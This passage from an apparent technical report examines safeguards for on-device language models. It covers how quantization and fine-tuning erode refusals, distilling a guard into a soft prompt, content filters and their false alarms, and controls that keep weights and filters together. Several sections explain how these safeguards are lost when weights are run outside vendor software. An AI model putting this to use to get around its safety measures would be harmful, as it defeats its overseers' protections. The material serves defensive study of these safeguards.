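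Developers who compress a model usually check the quality of its answers and assume that its refusals are intact too. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, quality scores fell little or not at all while refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points. The worst was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide which errors matter most. Kadadekar also looked for warning signs inside the models, such as changes in the internal pattern associated with refusing, and found none that reliably identified the dangerous copies.

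Two of those ten were copies of Llama 3.2 3B, whose refusal rates fell by 21 to 23 points. Kaya found the same model more cautious at 4 bits. The two researchers used different compression methods and requests, so the results don't contradict each other, but they rule out any simple rule such as "4 bits makes Llama less safe".

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a similar split within one model. Qwen3 4B fulfilled more harmful requests than the original after plain 4-bit rounding, and fewer after AWQ. The differences are small. Plain rounding raised the count from 44 to 57 out of 300, which could easily be chance. It also raised compliance with requests for deception from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

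The smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, seemed to refuse about half as often after plain 4-bit rounding. But 42% of its responses on that test were incoherent by the researchers' measure, up from 3% before rounding, so the judge may have counted some gibberish as compliance. The model's score on a programming test also fell from 41% to 9%. Damage this severe doesn't make the model safe, but it does leave it not very useful to criminals.

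*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) covers how often five models refused harmful medical requests. Training affected their refusal rates more than compression did. Before compression, the rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. The lowest belonged to a model that had been trained on medicine but had no instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to respond to requests. When compressed to 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B refused noticeably less often and Llama 3.1 8B slightly more often.

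The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused or otherwise failed to fulfil, so higher figures mean more caution. The studies used different requests and judges, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Compressed to | At 16 bits | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | 8 bits | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 bits | 55.0% | 65.2% |
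| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 8 bits | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 4 bits, plain rounding | 85.3% | 81.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 4 bits, AWQ | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 8 bits | 43.3% | 40.2% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 4 bits, plain rounding | 43.3% | 22.4% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 4 bits, AWQ | 43.3% | 39.8% |
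| *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* | Qwen2.5 7B | 4 bits | 37.3% | 30.7% |

These researchers compressed finished models. Apple instead simulates the rounding during training and then trains a recovery adapter. In 2024 it used the same pre-training and post-training data for that adapter as for the model itself, so refusals could recover along with everything else. The compression results that Apple published in 2025 cover only mathematics and general knowledge, and Kadadekar's ten bad copies show why such scores can't show whether refusals recovered. The researchers' findings apply most directly to Microsoft's Aion Instruct, because anyone may now make and share smaller copies of its published weights without testing what the copies refuse.

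### Why further training wears refusals down

Further training changes a model much more deliberately than rounding does. Each step moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the new examples:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where *L* is the error on the new data and η sets the size of the step. Refusals come into this only if the new data contains some. If it consists of 1,000 customer questions with helpful answers, every step rewards answering, and nothing pushes back when a step happens to weaken a refusal. The developer needn't intend any harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that ordinary, harmless data can wear down refusals too, though less than harmful data does.

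The usual remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data, as Apple and Google do for their own adapters. This works only if the developer wants to keep the model's refusals. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) argues that anyone with access to a model's parameters can later modify its safety training, and concludes that the software around the model must take on more of the responsibility. Anyone who runs the weights outside the vendor's system chooses that software themselves.

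Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to train away, for example by simulating an attacker's training during their own and adjusting the weights to resist it. The results so far are discouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that two prominent safeguards of this kind could fail after fairly small changes to the test conditions. Filtering the pre-training data has worked better. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, it withstood further training more than ten times as well as safeguards added after pre-training. This is strong evidence for keeping knowledge out of a model rather than training the model to refuse, but only for the kinds of knowledge that a filter can find and a vendor can do without.

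Vendors can also let outsiders retrain a built-in model, as Apple did in its version 26 systems. *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple's guide to its toolkit, suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for teaching the model a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter took up about 160 MB. An adapter can change the model's behaviour, and Apple's listed reasons for making one included the need for the model to follow a particular style, format or policy.

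Apple's format for training data had special fields for improving safety, and Apple told developers in its guide to evaluate their adapters for safety as well as quality. Developers also needed Apple's approval to deploy an adapter in an app, but not to train or test one on their own machines. The guide has no figures on how much a typical adapter changed the model's refusals. A developer who trained an adapter on a thousand examples of a company's house style, none of them refusals, might have made the model less cautious without noticing, especially since Apple's filters stayed on and would have caught many of the resulting answers.

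Apple dropped adapters with version 27. The reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* gives no reason, so calling this a safety measure would be a guess. The burden of retraining adapters for every new model is reason enough to drop them. Another reply, in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, points developers who want more customisation to Core AI, a newer Apple framework.

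Microsoft still supports adapters for Phi Silica, which developers can load through experimental Windows interfaces to give the model a house style or specialised vocabulary. It recommends watching for changes in behaviour and retraining the adapter if necessary. But Microsoft hasn't published a refusal rate for the original model, so developers who want to check whether an adapter has weakened its refusals would have to measure that rate themselves, and the filters would interfere with the measurement.

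### Distilling a guard model into a soft prompt

Separate filters use memory, which is scarce on phones. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, looked for a way to get the benefit of a filter without running one.

The starting point was a main model paired with a guard model. The guard checks each request together with the finished answer, and if it classifies the answer as unsafe, the user gets a fixed refusal instead. For a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, adding a guard of similar size raised the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests from 71% to 99%. It also doubled memory use and raised the computation for each token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations.

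The researchers replaced the guard with a soft prompt. Before a language model processes a request, it turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, 100 in this study, placed in front of these. The extra vectors don't correspond to any words, and training can give them whatever values work best.

During training, the main model answered a request, and the guard estimated the probability *s* that the answer was safe. Training then adjusted the soft prompt to make the model likely to give its original answer when *s* was high and the fixed refusal when *s* was low. Nobody had to label requests by hand because the guard judged the answers. The stronger of the two training sets had 10,000 prompts, and the researchers used each one only once.

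The aim was to reduce the total variation distance *d* between the replies of the guarded pair and those of the model with the soft prompt. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of replies. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never give the same reply. Alfarra and colleagues proved that for any score between −1 and 1, the two systems' average scores differ by at most 2*d*. If *d* were 0.05, the averages would differ by at most 0.1. Since "safe or unsafe" can be written as such a score, this amounts to a safety guarantee, but only for requests on which *d* is small. Training reduces the average *d* on the training prompts but does not guarantee a small *d* for an unusual request from a stranger.

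The experiments covered four models quantized to 4 bits: Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, and Llama models of about 1 and 3 billion parameters. All four became safer. For Gemma and the larger Llama, the soft prompt improved the safety score by 20% on harmful requests unlike those in training, while adding less than 10% to computation and less than 1% to memory use. On prompts designed to get past refusals, the two Llama models gained only a little over 5%. Adapters with the same number of trained parameters did worse than soft prompts, sometimes by more than 20%.

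The safety scores may overstate how well the method works, because the guard model used to train the soft prompt and the larger model that graded the results both belong to the Llama Guard family and may share blind spots. The method also made the model less useful. In tests on a phone, its score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 65.4%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. Alfarra and colleagues call the loss minimal, but a four-point drop in mathematics is noticeable for a small model that already got nearly half of the problems wrong.

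It is tempting to say that this method moves the guard into the model, but the base weights never change. If *P* is the soft prompt, the phone computes

*p*(*y* | *P*, *x*; θ).

Training changed only the soft prompt *P*, not the weights θ. Anyone who runs the weights without *P* gets *p*(*y* | *x*; θ), the original model with its original refusals. An adapter also starts out separate from the weights, but a vendor can add the adapter's correction to the weight matrix and distribute only the sum. A vendor can't do this with a soft prompt because it is an input.

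Keeping the soft prompt separate from the weights would let a vendor send out an improved version as a very small download. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, where each vector has 3,072 numbers, a soft prompt of 100 vectors takes up about 0.6 MB at 16 bits. The soft prompt would also protect requests sent through an alternative front end, as long as the vendor's software added it to every request. If the weights were run outside that software, the person running them would have to add the soft prompt, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

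## Filters and instructions around the model

Content filters, lists of blocked terms and fixed instructions are separate from the weights, so, like a soft prompt, they are missing when someone runs the weights elsewhere. Vendors use them because they catch things that refusal training misses and because vendors can change them without retraining the model. But they also block harmless requests, and app developers have complained about this.

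### What each part can catch

A classifier used as an input filter gives each request *x* a score *p*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The software blocks the request if *p*(*x*) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold chosen by the vendor. The main model has learned to follow instructions and be helpful as well as to refuse, and a cleverly worded request can exploit conflicts between these behaviors. A classifier is less vulnerable to this kind of persuasion because it only scores requests, although people can still find wording that scores too low. Blocking a request early also saves the cost of running the main model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

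An output filter can catch harmful answers to requests that look harmless. Refusal training is weaker here because whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply, before most of the answer exists. An output filter can check the complete answer and withhold it. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat input and output filtering as separate decisions. Only an input filter can keep a request from reaching the model, but it can't take account of what the model writes.

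Checking output delays the response because the software has to hold text back until the filter has checked it. This is awkward in an app that displays an answer word by word. According to Microsoft's platform card for Phi Silica, the filters run more often when an app displays text this way and slow the model down a little.

A blocklist is much cruder than a classifier but more dependable within its narrow range. Ordinary software will find a listed term every time it appears, whereas refusal training only makes a refusal likely. But lists can't take context into account, so one that blocks a slur in an insult also blocks it in a news report about the insult. Microsoft's guidelines for responsible development on Windows mention a default blocklist that works on the device alongside the classifiers. In Apple's 2025 talk for developers, the company's safety engineer suggested that the maker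 of a trivia game could add a list of keywords to avoid, or train a classifier for a more robust solution.

Lists can also reduce false alarms. The input check that Zhou and colleagues built for small models first compares a request with patterns typical of harmless questions and admits any match. It checks the remaining requests with a list of forbidden patterns and a classifier, either of which can reject them.

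Fixed instructions, unlike filters and lists, act through the model. The vendor or app developer writes them, and the software puts them in front of every request. They can prevent answers that would be acceptable elsewhere by accounting for details that refusal training can't, such as that an app is a diary for teenagers. In Apple's example, the developer of a diary app tells the model to respond to negative entries with empathy. The engineer warned that such instructions are "not bulletproof", since the model may fail to follow them.

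Instructions probably protect best when the task is narrow. Google's *Send custom requests with Gemini Nano direct model access* compares two ways for an Android app to use the model. The ready-made features have a built-in prompt and a fixed adapter, so the summariser can produce only one to three bullet points and the rewriting feature offers only preset styles. A person who gives the summariser a dangerous document mostly gets back a shorter version of what they already had. Direct access removes that limit because the developer can write any prompt. AICore's filters still apply, but the developer has to decide what users may ask for.

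### What Simon could establish from outside

Apple describes its guardrails only in general terms. Simon's measurements add some detail about how they ran on one computer, a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory, in late October 2026. Because Simon worked only from outside, Simon observed some of the findings directly but inferred others from what a name appears to mean.

| Finding | Basis |
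|---|---|
| A separate safety process took 0.7 GiB of the 2.0 GiB that the main and safety models held | Observed |
| The safety process holds two models of 300 million parameters each, with their own smaller tokenizer | Observed from outside, without opening the models |
| The two models screen the request | Inferred from their names, a safety classifier and a guard for images |
| The system has a text sanitiser, a list of forbidden output tokens and a safety configuration for output | Named in the log |
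| Which process runs these output checks, and what the list contains | Not established |
| Apple can update the safety models without touching the main model | Concluded from the separate process and tokenizer |

The filters use a surprisingly large share of the memory. They have 600 million parameters in total, compared with 20 billion in the main model, yet the safety process held 0.7 GiB and the main process only 1.3 GiB. Most of the main model stays in flash storage until a prompt needs it. The filters may also be less compressed. If the safety process's memory holds almost nothing but weights, each weight takes about 10 bits, compared with roughly 2 in the main model. This is a rough estimate, because the process presumably needs some memory for other things.

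The separate tokenizer suggests that the safety models work on plain text rather than the main model's internal calculations. Such a filter can check text from any model, so Apple could keep using it after replacing the main model.

The names in the log are less informative about output. A list of forbidden tokens could contain slurs or, just as plausibly, formatting markers that users should never see. The log is good evidence that Apple checks answers on the device, as Apple says it does, but it can't show how strict the checks are.

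### Defaults on Windows, Android and in Chrome

Of the three vendors, Microsoft gives the most detail about its filter settings. Windows checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and can assign one text to several of these categories. The filters are on by default. An app can set a different level for each category, and can set prompts and answers separately, so a crime-writing app might allow more violence in its stories without allowing more hate. Microsoft's cloud service has a similar scheme, which grades each category as safe, low, medium or high.

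The names of the levels are easy to misread because they describe the severity of what the filter lets through, so "low" is stricter than "medium", the default. Microsoft lists "high" as not available. Its description is also inconsistent about content with a severity of exactly 3. It says that Windows blocks anything with a severity of 3 or more, but also that the default level returns content with a severity from 0 to 3. A developer would have to test which happens.

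According to the platform card, Windows keeps blocking the most severe content even when an app adjusts the filter levels. That would give every app a minimum level of protection that its developer can't remove. But in its transparency note for Phi Silica, Microsoft tells developers to "always enable" moderation in user-facing apps, which would be unnecessary if they couldn't turn it off. Microsoft also says in the note that the filters reduce but don't eliminate the risk from adversarial prompts, and recommends adding human review and a way for users to report problems. The filters behave identically on all supported hardware.

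Google publishes much less about Android. Its developer guide mentions AICore's filters but gives no harm categories, severity levels or thresholds for them, so developers can't tell from it what the filters will block.

More is public about Chrome, because Google develops most of the browser's code openly in the Chromium project. Chromium's source code defines a text safety model that is separate from the language model. It scores text in several categories, and each browser feature has its own settings for which scores count as safe. The Chromium change *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature* moved the safety requirement from one global setting into each feature's settings. It also lets Chrome load the safety model and a language-detection model alongside the base model, whether or not the current feature requires them. Language detection presumably helps because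 a safety classifier is reliable only in languages it has learned.

*Chrome AI Frameworks & Models*, an inventory by the marketing agency DEJAN, lists both this text safety model and a broader one that replaces it. The code and the inventory show what Chrome can check, but not which features have the check switched on today or at what threshold.

Chrome's developers acknowledge the limits of these filters. Chromium's guidelines for language models ask for "reasonable safety filters" on output "where possible", but the project's security FAQ, which DEJAN reproduces, states that the guardrails "do not form a security boundary". If someone types a prompt that produces inappropriate text, Google doesn't count it as a vulnerability and asks the person to use the feedback button. It may count as a vulnerability if a malicious web page makes an AI feature leak information or take an unintended action.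 The distinction is sensible because a malicious page harms someone else, while a person who types such a prompt has only fooled a classifier on their own computer.

| System | What the filters check | Default | What an app can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's framework | Instructions, prompts, tool calls and answers | On | A relaxed setting for plain-text output |
| Windows, Phi Silica | Prompts and answers, in four harm categories | On, at medium | The level for each category, for prompts and answers separately |
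| Android, AICore | Input and output | On | No setting in Google's guide |
| Chrome | Text, in several categories | Depends on the feature | Chrome's developers configure each feature |

### How much a guard model helps, and what it costs

Microsoft has released no figures on how well its filters work, and Google's guide and Apple's talk include none. Researchers have measured other guards. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests a guard called Jev around a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Jev answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, and here the question was whether a text is harmful. The test used 720 harmful prompts, 520 from AdvBench, a set of mostly blatant requests, and 200 from XSTest, which is harder. The 250 harmless prompts also came from XSTest and contain alarming words, such as "What is suicide?".

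Without the guard, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts. With the guard as an input filter that blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more, it answered 2.4%. The filter also raised the share of harmless prompts that got no answer from 1.2% to 10.8%.

The model was apparently the version without instruction training, so it had little tendency to refuse, and the filter had more to block than it would with a typical built-in model. But the guard in the Qualcomm study of soft prompts produced a similar proportional improvement with a model that already responded safely to most harmful requests.

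Cognetti and Krishnamachari published the counts at each stage, so readers can check whether the guard and the model missed the same prompts. The guard blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, and the model refused 5 of the remaining 22. If the two layers' misses were unrelated, the model would have answered about 16 prompts, and it answered 17. Multiplying the miss rates therefore gave a good estimate here, but 22 prompts are too few to establish that the misses are unrelated, and the misses of a model with stronger refusal training might overlap more with those of its filter.

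A second design tried to avoid needless refusals. It blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or more and admitted those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it let the model answer and then had Jev check the answer. This cut refusals of harmless prompts to 4.0%, but the model answered 5.6% of the harmful ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers raised the simple filter's threshold until it also refused 4.0% of harmless prompts. It then let through fewer harmful prompts than the second design.

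| Design | Harder harmful prompts answered | All harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.0% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 7.5% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Input filter with output check for doubtful cases | 18.5% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Input filter, more lenient threshold | 14.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Output check for doubtful cases, retuned | 12.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

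The last two rows overstate how well both designs perform, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts used for the comparison. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both designs refused 14.0% of harmless prompts, although the target was at most 10%. The best version of the elaborate design no longer used its output check.

The measured effect of the filter's threshold also depends heavily on the test set. At a threshold of 0.5, the model answered only 2 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, and the number stayed low over a wide range of thresholds. Results on the harder XSTest prompts varied much more with the threshold. A vendor that tested only on AdvBench might conclude that the threshold hardly matters and pick a lenient one.

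A reply counted as "answered" if it reached the user and contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, whether or not it was harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the replies to harmful prompts and judged 34 of them harmful. If that proportion holds generally, the unguarded model answered 73% of the harmful prompts but gave a harmful reply to only about 62%.

Checking the output achieved little. In the original version of the second design, it stopped replies to 7 harmful prompts and 6 harmless ones, possibly because Jev received the reply without the question. A few sentences about chokeholds may be harmless in a judo lesson but dangerous in a plan to hurt somebody, and Jev blocked both the judo question and the reply to it. Missing context also weakened the final check in Zhou and colleagues' system, where accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when they withheld the reference material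 that the system had retrieved earlier.

*Safe responses matter* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, argues the opposite, that guards refuse too often because they judge the request and ignore the answer. It notes that a model often responds to a risky question with a warning or a reference to the law, and an input filter that blocks the question prevents such a response. Jev's results partly support this. The input filter blocked "What is suicide?" with a score of 0.59, while the model's answer scored 0.03. Judging the answer helps when the question only sounds harmful, but the guard probably needs the question too.

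### Why false alarms outnumber catches

XSTest consists of prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so a refusal rate of 10.8% on it doesn't mean that one in nine ordinary requests would fail. *PGuard* (2026) also tested its guard variants on harmless text from real use, where they blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of requests on average and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers. On two test sets of tricky harmless prompts, including XSTest, they blocked 6% to 15% of requests, and a rival guard blocked 22%.

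Even 4% is a lot for software that people use all day. Someone whose phone summarises 50 messages a day would lose two of the summaries. And since nearly all requests to a built-in model are presumably harmless, most of the requests that a filter blocks may be harmless as well. Suppose a share *h* of requests is harmful, and the filter stops a share *s* of these and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then the share of blocks that are mistakes is

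*f*(1 − *h*) / (*f*(1 − *h*) + *sh*).

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with *s* = 97% and *f* = 4%, roughly the rates in the two studies, correctly blocks 97 out of 100,000 requests and wrongly blocks about 4,000, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. The share of mistakes is much lower on a public chatbot, where more people test the limits. In one of the test sets that Artificial Analysis used, which came from a public chatbot demonstration, about 7% of prompts were toxic. At that rate, 35% of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes.

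A developer who sees mostly false alarms may reasonably conclude that the filter is broken, even though the vendor sees it stop 97% of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis compared a range of guard models on 7,232 prompts and concluded that none was best for every product. A clinic might accept many false alarms to avoid one dangerous answer, but the developer of a fiction-writing tool might not. The vendor of a built-in model has to choose a default for both apps before either exists, which is a good reason to offer adjustable levels.

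### Complaints from developers and Apple's relaxed setting

Developers of apps for Apple devices ran into this problem as soon as they could use the model. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, which began during the summer 2025 test period, the developer of a news app reported that the filters rejected many political articles from mainstream outlets and any article about someone dying. Another developer, who was building a camping assistant, got errors on more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to pitch a tent. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, the error involved text about *Murderbot*, a science-fiction series on Apple's own streaming service.

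These reports came from people with a problem, so they can't show how often the filters failed overall. Some of the errors may not have been safety decisions. According to Azish, in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models*, harmless prompts can also trigger the error when the model's files are missing or the language and region settings are wrong. The filters' behaviour also depends on language, so an Apple engineer asked developers to include their Siri language when reporting a false alarm. Apple trained its guardrail models partly on data specific to each language.

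A developer in the thread tested an app on personal journal entries, and an entry about a violent crime against a friend triggered Apple's filter. This is harder to dismiss as a problem of new software, because people write about such events in their journals when they happen. The developer was considering either leaving the model out of that part of the app or switching to a downloaded model whenever the filter raised an error. Switching would send the most sensitive entries to a model without Apple's filters. Overly strict filters can therefore reduce safety by driving developers to models without them.

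Apple's engineer apologised for the false alarms and pointed developers to the relaxed setting, which Apple documents for tasks that transform existing text, such as summarising news. The setting makes sense for these tasks because someone who asks for a summary of an article about a murder already has the article, and the summary is unlikely to tell them anything more dangerous. The engineer warned that the setting isn't appropriate for every app and that the model might still refuse, as it did for the news developer who got written refusals instead of errors.

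The setting applies only when the model produces plain text. Apple's framework can also produce structured output, where the model fills in fields the developer has defined, such as a name, a nationality and a date of birth. The normal filters stay on for structured output, regardless of what the app requests. Apple may have made this distinction because apps tend to use structured output to create new content and plain text to reword existing content, but this is a guess.

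In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of a snooker app describes a problem the limit caused in August 2026. The filters blocked a question about Judd Trump, a professional player, presumably because of his surname. All the facts came from the developer's own verified database. With the relaxed setting, the model answered correctly in plain text, but the app needed structured output to display a player card, and the filters still blocked that.

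The snooker case shows that a filter working on text alone can miss context. The filter apparently gave too little weight to the app's instruction to treat the names as those of sportspeople. The model could evidently follow that instruction, since it answered as soon as the filter allowed it. A larger classifier might make better use of context, but it would also take up more memory on the phone.

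### Changing the filters without retraining the model

Fixing a filter is much easier than retraining a model to correct one bad refusal, which is slow and may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A vendor can add a term to the filter's list or change a threshold. If the classifier itself is at fault, the vendor can retrain a model of 300 million parameters instead of one with 20 billion. Zhou and colleagues designed their system around this advantage by keeping the moderation rules and thresholds in configuration files, so that whoever runs the system can revise the safeguards, or replace the language model, without redoing the other.

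Some newer classifiers, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, read a plain-language policy along with the text they judge, so a developer can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy. But Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, as many as the smaller of Apple's two on-device models, so it is probably too large to use as a filter on a phone. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which describes a similar but larger classifier, reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning from a written policy can take a lot of time and computing power. For now, a small classifier that the vendor retrains occasionally seems a better fit for a built-in model.

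Apple has promised to keep updating both its model and its safety system. Developers reported the false alarm about the capital of France in one test version in 2025 and found it fixed in the next. This shows how quickly a vendor can correct such a flaw, although a new test version may change the model as well as the filters.

How quickly a filter update reaches users depends on how the vendor delivers it. Google's guide to model management in Chrome covers updates to the base model and its adapters but doesn't mention the safety models, so it isn't clear how often Chrome checks for new versions of those.

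Easy updates can break a working app feature even when the app's developer has changed nothing. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, the developer learned of the problem from users' complaints. The relaxed setting did not help because the app produced structured output. In its 2025 talk, Apple advised developers to build a collection of test prompts and run them automatically, which would at least let them find such a change before users do.

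Vendors also have trouble finding out what to fix. They get no record of what the filters blocked on people's devices, so Apple's engineer asked developers to submit the prompts that had failed. The resulting evidence is lopsided, because people report a blocked camping question but hardly anyone reports a harmful answer that they wanted and received. A vendor that adjusted its filters only in response to complaints would tend to make them more lenient over time. Apple says it also uses evaluation data, which can correct for this if the tests include enough harmful requests. Microsoft advises app developers to track how often the filters trigger, where privacy law allows. A count wouldn't reveal anyone's text, and a sudden jump would show that an update had gone wrong.

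## Who may call the model: technical controls and licence terms

Filters and fixed instructions work only on requests that pass through them, so vendors try to prevent other software from using the model without these safeguards. Technical controls stop other software from reading the weights or calling the model without permission, and licence terms forbid some of what the controls can't prevent. Both restrain app developers, who want to publish under their own name, more than they restrain someone using the model privately on their own computer.

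### A service that keeps the weights to itself

The main control is the system service that runs the model. This service returns text to apps but never gives them the weights. The operating system gives each running program its own memory and limits which files it may open, so an ordinary app can't simply read the weights from the service. An app that includes its own model has no such separation, and its developer has the weights and decides whether to filter anything.

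Android also restricts which software may "bind" to the service, or open a connection to call its functions. Because Google changes AICore's list of permitted system packages only with a full system update, apps, including malware posing as an app, can't add themselves to it. Other developers' apps use the model through Google's published interfaces.

Google presents this rule as a privacy measure. Under a related rule, AICore gets new models through a companion app called Private Compute Services. The app is open source, so outsiders can check how it handles the traffic. Both rules mainly keep users' text from leaking to other software. They also help keep the weights and filters together, but Google doesn't claim in its guide that they would stop a phone's owner from separating them.

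How much an owner can do depends on the device. On most phones, the owner can install apps and change settings, but the phone runs only an operating system signed by its maker. The owner of a PC can usually install drivers, which run with the system's own privileges, or replace the operating system. On a company laptop, the administrator is the employer, who may want tighter limits than the vendor does. Chrome lets employers set such limits. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), a proposal to open Chrome's Prompt API to all websites, mentions one policy that lets employers stop Chrome from downloading the model. Another blocks the programming interfaces for the model but leaves Chrome's other on-device features working.

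| Control | What it prevents | What it assumes about the device's owner |
|---|---|---|
| System service that holds the weights | Apps reading the weights or skipping the filters | The owner doesn't use administrator rights to look inside the service |
| List of software that may connect | Other software talking to the service directly | The owner runs the maker's version of the system |
| Signed updates | Malware or a faulty download replacing the model or filters | The owner leaves the signature check in place |
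| Encrypted storage | People copying readable weights from the disk | The owner can't get the key or read the service's memory |
| App identity | Apps calling the model anonymously | The owner isn't also the app's developer |
| Token on request | Unapproved developers publishing apps that use the model | The owner uses published apps |

### Signatures, encryption and protected hardware

A signature lets a device check that a file came from the vendor. The vendor computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The device computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with a matching public key built into the system. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails and the system can refuse to load the file. This is a good defence against malware that replaces the model with one whose refusals have been trained away, and the same check can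 protect the filters. Signing does not keep the file secret, since anyone who can read a signed file can copy it.

A vendor can guard against copying by encrypting the weights, keeping the key in a security chip, and having the chip release it only if the device has started with approved software. Someone who copies the file or removes the disk then cannot read the weights. This adds little overhead, because the device decrypts the file as it loads it, and many phones and laptops already have circuits that do this for everything in storage. Encryption may be one reason why RSAC's researchers found no direct way to access the readable weights of Apple's model, though the separation between apps and the system service could also explain it.

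The weights have to be readable in memory while the model runs, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a language model on a phone. A person who controls the whole machine may be able to reach memory that ordinary apps can't.

Some processors narrow this gap with a protected area that even the operating system can't read. Device makers use such areas for payment keys and fingerprint data, which take up little space. A language model is much less suited to such an area. To write one token, a conventional model has to read all of its weights. If the weights take up 0.75 GB and the model writes 30 tokens a second, the chip reads 22.5 GB of weights every second. The protected area would need room for the whole model and would have to include the fast chip that does the calculations. Without that chip, answers would be much slower and use more of the battery.

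As a compromise, a vendor could run only a few of the model's layers in the protected area. The device would then have to pass intermediate results in and out of that area for every token, which takes time. Most of the weights would also stay exposed.

A leak of weights also has wider consequences than a leak of a payment key. A thief who extracts the key from one phone can attack one account. But every copy of a given built-in model has the same weights, so one extraction is enough for everybody who later receives the file. If each of *N* devices independently has a probability *p* of leaking its weights, the probability of at least one leak is

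1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 100 million devices each had an independent one-in-100-million chance of leaking the file (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Real leaks wouldn't be independent, since a flaw in one machine usually exists in every machine of the same type. Still, protection that would be excellent for one person's bank account may be inadequate for a file that 100 million people have.

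Hardware protection is still worth having. It makes copying the weights difficult enough to need unusual skill or a newly discovered flaw. It can also withhold the key from a modified system, so an owner who replaces the operating system loses access to the model. But the protection has to last for as long as anyone wants the weights, and the owner can keep the machine offline and unpatched while studying it for years. A vendor that repairs a flaw can't retrieve weights that have already been copied.

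Strong hardware requirements also conflict with a vendor's wish to reach as many machines as possible. A vendor can't expect a cheap PC without a graphics chip to have a protected area large enough for a language model.

### Microsoft's tokens for Phi Silica

An app can use Phi Silica only if it has a package identity, which identifies the app to Windows, and declares that it uses the system's AI models. Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting* tells developers who get an access error to check both. The declaration is useful to anyone reviewing the app, but the developer writes it, and Windows cannot check how the developer intends to use the model.

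Phi Silica is also a Limited Access Feature, Microsoft's term for a part of Windows that developers need special authorisation to use. A developer asks Microsoft for a token, and the app presents it to unlock the feature. Microsoft's Chinese-language tutorial for a simple chat app, *教程:使用 Phi Silica 和 WinUI 3 创建聊天应用*, includes this step in its sample code, with places for the token and an attestation string that Microsoft supplies. The process lets Microsoft learn which developers want to use the model and turn some of them down, but it doesn't affect what the app's users may ask.

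In December 2025 Microsoft warned that apps using Phi Silica might have trouble with the tokens, and recommended its experimental releases, which didn't require them. Apps built on those releases can't go into the Microsoft Store, and Microsoft doesn't support them for production use. Developers therefore needed a token to publish an app, but people could use Phi Silica on their own PCs without one.

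This was not necessarily a safety failure, because apps without a token still called the model through Windows, where the content filters run, and Microsoft may reasonably worry more about apps that reach many people. The token requirement was also still in the tutorial in April 2026, and Microsoft still gives the Phi Silica interface as its example of a limited-access feature.

It is less clear what a token would achieve for Phi Silica's successor, Aion Instruct, because its weights are published. If Microsoft requires a token for this model too, a developer whom it turns down could still use those weights without the filters.

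### When one interface weakens another

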